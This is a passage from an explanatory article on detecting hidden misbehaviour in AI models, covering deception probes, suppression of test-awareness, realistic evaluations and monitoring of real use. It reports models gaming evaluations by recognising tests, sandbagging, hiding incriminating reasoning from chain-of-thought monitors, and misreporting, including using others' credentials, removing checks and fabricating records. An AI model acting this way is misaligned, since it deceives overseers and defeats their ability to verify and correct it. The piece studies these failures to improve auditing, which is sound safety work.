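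AuditBench is the best evidence so far on which tools find more, and it currently favours output-based ones. It does not measure false accusations, since every model had something to find, and its results may not carry over to other problems. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which investigators with access only to outputs could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. They also cite a study in which an automated investigator compared a model's activations before and after narrow training. It identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than investigators who only questioned the model. This method requires a copy of the model from before the training, which a developer would have but a customer usually would not.

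### Probes for deceptive answers

A probe can also monitor individual answers. Seth and Sankarapu report that linear probes have distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers at Apollo Research, who produced these figures, judged the probes not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

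One difficulty is the probe's 1% false alarm rate. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers will include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. For half of its warnings to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 30,000 honest answers without a false alarm, which is feasible.

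Choosing those honest answers is a harder problem. The Apollo researchers set the 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations unrelated to deception. A probe might give many more false alarms on a detective story, a game of poker or a history of espionage, where the model represents deception without deceiving anyone. The deceptive answers also came from scenarios the researchers devised, so the 95% to 99% detection rate may not hold for a kind of deception they did not think of.

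Seth and Sankarapu give another example of a state that outputs do not show. In some reasoning models, probes detect an intention to refuse a harmful request, but this intention drops sharply just before the answer. Detecting the drop may help engineers repair the model, but someone who only wants to know how often the model complies can count the answers in which it does.

### Making the model treat a test as real

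Developers have also used internal evidence to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test. They find a direction in the activations that represents being in a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the original result was probably too favourable. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

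In 2025 Tim Hua and co-workers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users. The researchers could confirm this because they already knew how the model behaved in both settings, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary model.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being in a test modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real requests and the tests would be accurate.

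Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to look at real attempts at misuse in the company's records. If the same representations are active there and the model refuses, that would support the second explanation.

The suppression may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz says that in Anthropic's tests it reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but, at least by some measures, had little effect on unspoken awareness. Heidari and colleagues could make models talk more about being in a test by pushing their activations in one direction, but pushing the opposite way did not consistently reduce such talk, partly because it was already rare. One model returned empty replies when pushed at some strengths. A model damaged in this way might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests, so researchers should also push the activations equally far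 in random directions and compare the results.

Researchers have good reason to investigate if a model misbehaves more after they suppress activations associated with recognising a test. No increase is weak evidence of safety, because the model may still recognise the test through other activations.

### More realistic tests

Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that the harder a test is to tell from real use, the less a model's behaviour can differ between the two. One response to evaluation awareness is therefore to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks in a simulation, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned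 behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test built from real conversations can still be distinguishable from real use. One technique removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even when they replaced the last nine messages, the models judging the conversations still responded to traces of the model that had written the rest. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can also reveal a test. Newer models may recognise tests that earlier ones did not, so developers have to keep measuring how recognisable their tests are.

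Hsu and Arnesen found that a wrong guess about a test's purpose changed models' behaviour a great deal, which suggests an easier improvement. Evaluators can check the models' reasoning for such guesses and redesign tests that many models misread. OpenAI has also started to track directly the gap between models' behaviour in tests and in real use.

### Monitoring in use

Developers can measure behaviour during real use, as the researchers who followed Volkswagen's cars did. OpenAI says it monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates tools. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of an earlier sample of internal programming conversations, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The true rates could be higher, because these figures include only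 cases that a monitor flagged and a person then confirmed.

A monitor has to detect failures, though it can do so without interpreting the model's weights. Part of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the chain of thought, and the company reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that its evidence so far comes largely from tests of this kind, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Probes are an obvious candidate for this.

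Models may also behave differently when they believe someone is monitoring them. If a model behaves well only under monitoring, a company that monitors everything will record good behaviour. Those records will be accurate while the monitoring lasts, but they would be a poor guide to how the model behaves unmonitored on a customer's own computers.

Between testing and ordinary use, OpenAI also runs auditing agents, which are language models given a lot of computing power to search for faults. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that stood in their way, and fabricating records without telling the user. The agents found these faults, which the fixed tests had not settled, by searching the models' outputs more intensively rather than by reading their activations.

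Monitoring works best for faults that are common enough to appear early and mild enough to undo. A company can correct a fabricated record once a monitor has flagged it. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the company needs evidence before release, when the only outputs available come from tests that the model may recognise. According to Business Standard, Anthropic intends to keep several separate arguments for the safety of its models, so that it does not rely on behavioural tests alone.
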